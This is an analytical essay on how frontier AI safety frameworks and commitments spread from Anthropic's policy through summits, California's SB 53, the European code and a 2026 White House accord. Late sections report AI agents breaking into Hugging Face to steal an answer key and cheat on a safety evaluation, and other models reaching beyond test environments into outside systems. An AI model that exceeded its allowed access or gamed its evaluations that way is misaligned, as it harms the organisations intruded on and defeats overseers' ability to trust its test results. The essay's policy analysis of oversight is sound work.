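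The British phrase is the kind of evidence we would expect from brokering, but Google DeepMind's testing schedule looks more like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic had also chosen three months, and both companies included a safety margin. Google DeepMind staff later compared their framework to Anthropic's and OpenAI's in a summary of their work (Google DeepMind, 2024).

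Google DeepMind was more cautious than Anthropic about making promises. It called its framework exploratory, aimed to implement it by early 2025, and had not yet decided which safeguards each threshold would require. If a model reached a warning level too early, the company could pause development or take other steps, such as running more precise tests.

The timing suggests that the summit also played a part. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced the document in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May, the Friday before the Seoul summit. Three days later, Google DeepMind (2024) said it hoped the summit would lead towards a common global approach to frontier safety. A critical forum post, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, expressed hope that the company had been rushing to publish something before Seoul and would soon add detail. If correct, this guess would explain why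 such an unfinished document came out when it did, but not why the company had been working on the subject since at least the previous October.

### What the Seoul pledge required

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies each promised to publish a framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. Each framework would set thresholds at which those risks became intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep it below the thresholds.

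The pledge gave companies a deadline and an outline but let them choose the thresholds. The outline closely follows the British guidance of 2023: assess the risks, set thresholds, attach safeguards and be ready to stop. Britain had written the guidance and was a host of both summits, so the most likely route for these ideas was from ARC Evals and Anthropic to British officials, and then to the companies that signed.

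Some of those companies seem to have looked at their rivals' work when they filled in the outline. In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would not release a model that reached its "high" threshold and would stop developing one that reached "critical". OpenAI had used the same two words for almost the same decisions. Amazon used the term "critical capability thresholds", which is close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". xAI instead relied heavily on models' scores in published tests.

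Companies that already had frameworks treated the Paris summit as a deadline too. Google DeepMind published a revised version on 4 February 2025, a week before the summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported. The revision added material on models that might deceive people. Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) called the Seoul commitments an important step towards common standards. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported to the Paris summit on what the company had done since Bletchley and Seoul. The summits could therefore affect a framework's content and the timing of its updates, even where they had not caused the company to adopt it.

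### Supplying a template or lobbying for it?

Anthropic could have influenced the spread of safety frameworks without lobbying. If a British official downloaded the RSP on 20 September 2023 and used its structure in the guidance, Anthropic supplied a template. If Amodei had written to Donelan in August asking her to get OpenAI and Google to adopt scaling policies, and she had then done so, that would have been successful lobbying. The guidance might read the same in both cases.

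The difference between publishing a framework and lobbying governments to require it matters because a template can spread even if its author never contacts a government. It also matters for judging Anthropic's motives, because publishing its own rules put no burden on its rivals.

Showing that lobbying caused the spread would require a dated request from Anthropic to a government, followed by that government's request to Anthropic's rivals, and ideally some sign that officials had not already planned to act. The published accounts of the September 2023 request contain no such evidence. Amodei met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in May 2023, but Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis were at the same meeting.

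The closest thing to such a request came slightly too late. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) gives answers the company sent in a letter dated 5 October. In them, Anthropic praised the government for promoting scaling policies and said it wished every frontier developer would adopt one. Seven months later, the British government helped get sixteen companies to promise to do so.

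This sequence is consistent with lobbying but is weak evidence of it. Officials had already asked Anthropic's rivals the same question, and Anthropic's letter in reply praised the officials for something they were already doing. The letter may have encouraged them to continue. Amodei's speech at Bletchley came even later.

The evidence that ARC influenced the government is stronger, because officials publicly thanked it for its help. But ARC did not sell AI models and had no rivals to burden. If it persuaded the government to promote frameworks, that was advocacy by a non-profit, which doesn't quite fit any of the three explanations. ARC Evals' work had helped to inspire the RSP, so its advice may have served Anthropic's interests without Anthropic having to advise the government itself.

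Private correspondence could change this account. The most useful letters would be those that Anthropic and ARC exchanged with Donelan's department between June and September 2023, and with the hosts of the Seoul summit in spring 2024.

### How well does each explanation fit?

Emulation best explains why OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks. Both knew of the RSP, mentioned it or similar policies in their own documents, and used effective compute to schedule their tests, an idea absent from the British guidance. Emulation poorly explains the behavior of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which still had no frameworks by May 2024, although three leading rivals did. If the example of respected competitors had been enough, at least one of the companies without a framework would probably have adopted one sooner.

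The same three companies are the best evidence that governments brokered the spread of frameworks. In September 2023, the British government asked them to describe their policies, and they replied without adopting frameworks. In May 2024, they signed a pledge with a deadline, and all three published frameworks within days of that deadline. By then, models had become more capable and more rivals had frameworks to copy, but those changes do not explain why three such different companies published in the same month.

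Brokering cannot easily explain the RSP. If Amodei's three months of work on it came just before its publication, he began well before the British request. The pledge was also only partly effective. Eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed it were still missing from METR's list of frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Governments could get companies to sign but had no penalty for those that did nothing afterwards.

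The best argument that a leader's lobbying spread frameworks is the order of events. Anthropic published a framework, officials promoted something very similar, and companies that had shown little interest then promised to adopt it. Anthropic had also told those officials that this was what it wanted. But the explanation fails for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two rivals that Anthropic had most reason to want bound. Both published their frameworks before the Seoul pledge and before Anthropic is known to have asked any legislature to require one.

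## What did rivals do once governments began to require frameworks?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft had all published frameworks, xAI's only in draft, at least ten months before California's SB 53 began to require them on 1 January 2026. None of the five therefore published its first framework because of SB 53, though the approaching American and European deadlines may have led several to publish fuller versions.

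Two companies wrote separate documents for the new laws while keeping their older policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI still used its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023 and has since been revised, to classify a new model in February 2026. The new documents did not necessarily contain new promises. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance document had evolved from practices it had followed for years.

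### Who signed the European code?

The European code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all three in the summer of 2025. OpenAI announced its decision ten days before Anthropic did, so it was not following Anthropic's example.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, and criticised the rest of the code, especially the copyright rules, as harmful to innovation. Keeping a safety framework was evidently the part it minded least, perhaps because it had already promised one at Seoul. Meta signed nothing. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

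Like Meta, xAI must still find another way to meet the duties it did not sign up to. SB 53 offers no such choice, because it applies to every developer above its thresholds. Meta refused to sign a detailed text written by outsiders, called SB 53 a positive step after it became law, and later helped write a voluntary accord of its own.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control over them, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also describes how Anthropic sorts models into tiers of capability, protects their weights and responds to safety incidents. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remains voluntary and sets out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be.

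Companies can reasonably keep two documents, because they would write down fewer ambitious goals if each one immediately became a legal duty. But the split also lets Anthropic decide which of its promises California can enforce.

The attorney general could argue that the RSP counts as a framework under SB 53 even if Anthropic calls it voluntary. The law defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the RSP fits that description fairly well. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could drop a safeguard from the RSP, but it would take a legal risk if it then told the public that the safeguard was still in place.

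### Which promises did the law hold in place?

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensured that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Version 3.0 of the RSP is a good test of that claim, because Anthropic released it less than eight weeks after the law took effect. The first column of the table relies on Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies.

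| What version 3.0 did to the promise | What SB 53 requires on the same point | Could Anthropic still drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the pause if risks were unacceptable | Nothing | Yes |
| Turned security against state-backed thieves into a recommendation for the industry | A description of how the company secures unreleased weights, with no set level | Yes |
| Dropped a written case that risks were acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A public summary of risk assessments at release | The written case, but not the summary |
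| Removed nuclear and radiological weapons and cyber operations | A framework that deals with all of these as catastrophic risks | Only from the RSP |
| Kept the existing ASL-3 protections | Compliance with whatever safeguards the legal framework contains | Yes, if it published the change and its reasons |

The law did best on subject matter. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new RSP for the missing categories, and guessed that Anthropic no longer thought them likely to lead to catastrophe. For cyberattacks, at least, that would have been unfortunate timing, since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its discoveries of software flaws in April. SB 53 meant that Anthropic still needed a public account of how it handled such risks, whatever the RSP left out. (Its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight,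 so it would not catch every criminal who uses a model as a tool.)

SB 53 did not protect Anthropic's more demanding promises, which would have required the company to pause, strengthen its security and make a written case for safety.

Anthropic abandoned the pause openly, publishing the new policy along with a long explanation by Holden Karnofsky. But if the RSP really is outside SB 53, the law was not the reason for this openness, and Anthropic could have deleted the promise without comment. SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to promises in their compliance frameworks, but Anthropic had made its most famous promise in the RSP.

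Version 3.0 also added a public risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund note that the contents seem broadly consistent with the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires and with the reports that signatories of the European code must give the regulator. Anthropic was therefore partly giving the public what it already had to give officials. Publication is still useful because it lets outside researchers criticise the reports.

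### The first alleged breach

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to stop a model with high cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If the group was right, OpenAI violated SB 53 whether or not the model harmed anyone.

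OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to OpenAI's tests and its internal safety advisers, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

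Both parts of this defence have problems. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, had read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. Even if it was, OpenAI could have fixed it before the release.

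SB 53 lets companies rewrite their frameworks, so OpenAI could easily have fixed the wording of its own. If it had added the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" in January, it could have released the same model with the same safeguards, and the complaint would have had no basis. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

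The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The complaint does not appear to have led to a public enforcement action, so nobody knows how a court would treat a framework with two plausible readings. If ambiguity is a good defence, the law gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to breach than a promise of safeguards "for any model rated high". New York's law may discourage vagueness, because it will require companies to describe their practices in detail from 2027.

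Still, SB 53 had made the complaint a legal matter. A year earlier, it would have been only about a broken promise. In the reply Nolan reports, OpenAI defended its compliance with the law and did not dismiss the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary statement.

### A breach the law was not written for

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter about the intrusion on 4 August. According to the letter, the intrusion lasted several days and was meant to steal an answer key so that the agent could cheat on its safety evaluation.

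It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in to California as a critical safety incident. The break-in caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it could probably count only under the clause on models that deceive their developers. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI could say it was testing the agents' ability to hack, but California could answer that a hacking test does not test whether a model will deceive its developer. The state would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

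Later that month, OpenAI asked for compulsory monitoring during training and testing. The request addresses a gap in SB 53, whatever else the company hoped to gain. Such monitoring takes computing power, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said its own new safeguards needed a meaningful amount.

In September, Altman wrote that OpenAI had moved past responsible scaling policies and preparedness frameworks, which he said had been useful but focused mainly on releasing finished models. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a step is safe enough to take, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Williams and Freund had worried in the spring that rivals would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI, at least, had added a safeguard by the autumn, but the summer's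 incidents are a likelier cause than SB 53, which does not require safety cases.

### What the White House accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

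- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

This looks more like a large company's accounting controls than like the RSP. The four layers contain no capability thresholds, no conditions for stopping and no duty to publish a framework. All six signatories were already on METR's list of companies with frameworks, so the accord could not have caused any of them to adopt one.

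The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company intends to review its agents' network traffic once a week and always does so, an auditor could report that the control works, even though an agent could spend six days inside another company's servers before anyone looked. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves.

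On 12 September, Amodei had asked for considerably more than the accord contains. He wanted embedded evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access, who would report incidents and judge the alignment of the models and of the training itself. The accord also omits his second step, common limits on the rate of progress. The accord does state that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

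### Who wrote the accord?

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the accord to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. At a state dinner for Xi Jinping on 24 September, he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, wrote a set of principles and sent them to other executives, while Huang gathered support.

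Politico gave much the same account, based on five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. All the sources are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) shows that the two outlets agree on the main point. Neither account, as Stan relays it, describes Amodei as taking part in the drafting.

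| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **May** | Trump postpones an order on voluntary government review of new models |
| **2 June** | He signs an order setting up voluntary access |
| **July** | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| **August** | The administration finishes its procedure for reviewing models before release |
| **12 September** | Amodei calls for embedded evaluators; Altman soon says OpenAI will have them too |
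| **24 September** | Zuckerberg and Johnson talk at the state dinner |
| **29 September** | Trump and six companies sign the accord |
| **4 October** | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" |
| **3 December** | The White House and the six companies set deadlines |

### A leader's lobbying, brokering or the summer's incidents?

The order of events is some evidence of lobbying by a leader. Seventeen days after Amodei asked every frontier developer to let in outside evaluators, five other companies agreed to outside assessment of some kind. Between those dates, Altman said that OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors" and would welcome a federal framework, but that companies should start without one.

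But a reluctant rival wrote the text, which suggests that a leader's lobbying did not work as described at the start. If it had, officials would have taken up Amodei's proposal and pressed it on reluctant rivals. According to *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese summary of American reporting, Zuckerberg had told Trump in August that he opposed an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, which Hassabis had proposed. He also wanted each laboratory to set its own pace.

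Officials were hardly receptive to Amodei either. Two days after his essay, Trump dismissed the worries about AI as a hoax. Vice President JD Vance warned that calls for regulation might be a Trojan horse for the companies that would benefit from it. If Amodei influenced the accord, it was probably by making it awkward for the industry to offer nothing. It makes sense for companies that fear a stricter law to offer a mild voluntary text, as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found with pollution.

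Government brokering explains the setting of the accord more than its content. The administration had been working on voluntary oversight for months. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump postponed his first order in May after technology executives objected, partly because they feared a later administration would make the review compulsory. *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* (Schwartz and Palazzolo) reports that by early August officials had finished a procedure under which developers could submit models before release. So the government did not need Amodei to get it interested in reviewing models. But that procedure covered the government's own review, and the idea of an accord seems to have come from Zuckerberg.

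The incidents had the clearest influence on the wording. One of the few specific demands in the 300-word agreement is for controls to stop models from breaking into computer systems when nobody meant them to. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had done this or come close. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had reported tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology.

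The incidents do not explain why the companies chose outside auditors over, say, better-isolated test environments, but outside auditing was already widely discussed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all proposed outside testing in June, and Illinois had made yearly audits mandatory in July. The incidents are the most likely reason the companies reached a deal that autumn, and its terms most likely came from a rival's wish for an undemanding deal.

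None of these accounts easily explains why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Nadella had publicly backed embedded evaluators, so reluctance to let outsiders in is not an obvious explanation.

### The deadline for hiring auditors

The accord had no penalties or timetable when the companies signed it. The timetable came later, and the government's role in it is clearer. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, which also includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House's AI task force adopted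 its charter in mid-October.

On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place, including some to stop models getting into systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This resembles the deal brokered in Seoul, where companies also made a pledge with a deadline, though here the companies had written most of the pledge themselves.

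The four-week deadline leaves little time to find a good auditor. In February, Anthropic had argued that broad outside review of its risk reports was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing for embedded evaluators since September, and the same people might satisfy both commitments. The other four signatories probably have more to do to meet the deadline, so on this one point the government is pressing Anthropic's rivals towards something Anthropic had promised first.

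A company that misses the deadline faces no fine under the accord, but it might under California law. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors. If a company includes its new auditor in its framework and then dismisses the auditor without changing the text, the attorney general can sue it for violating the framework.
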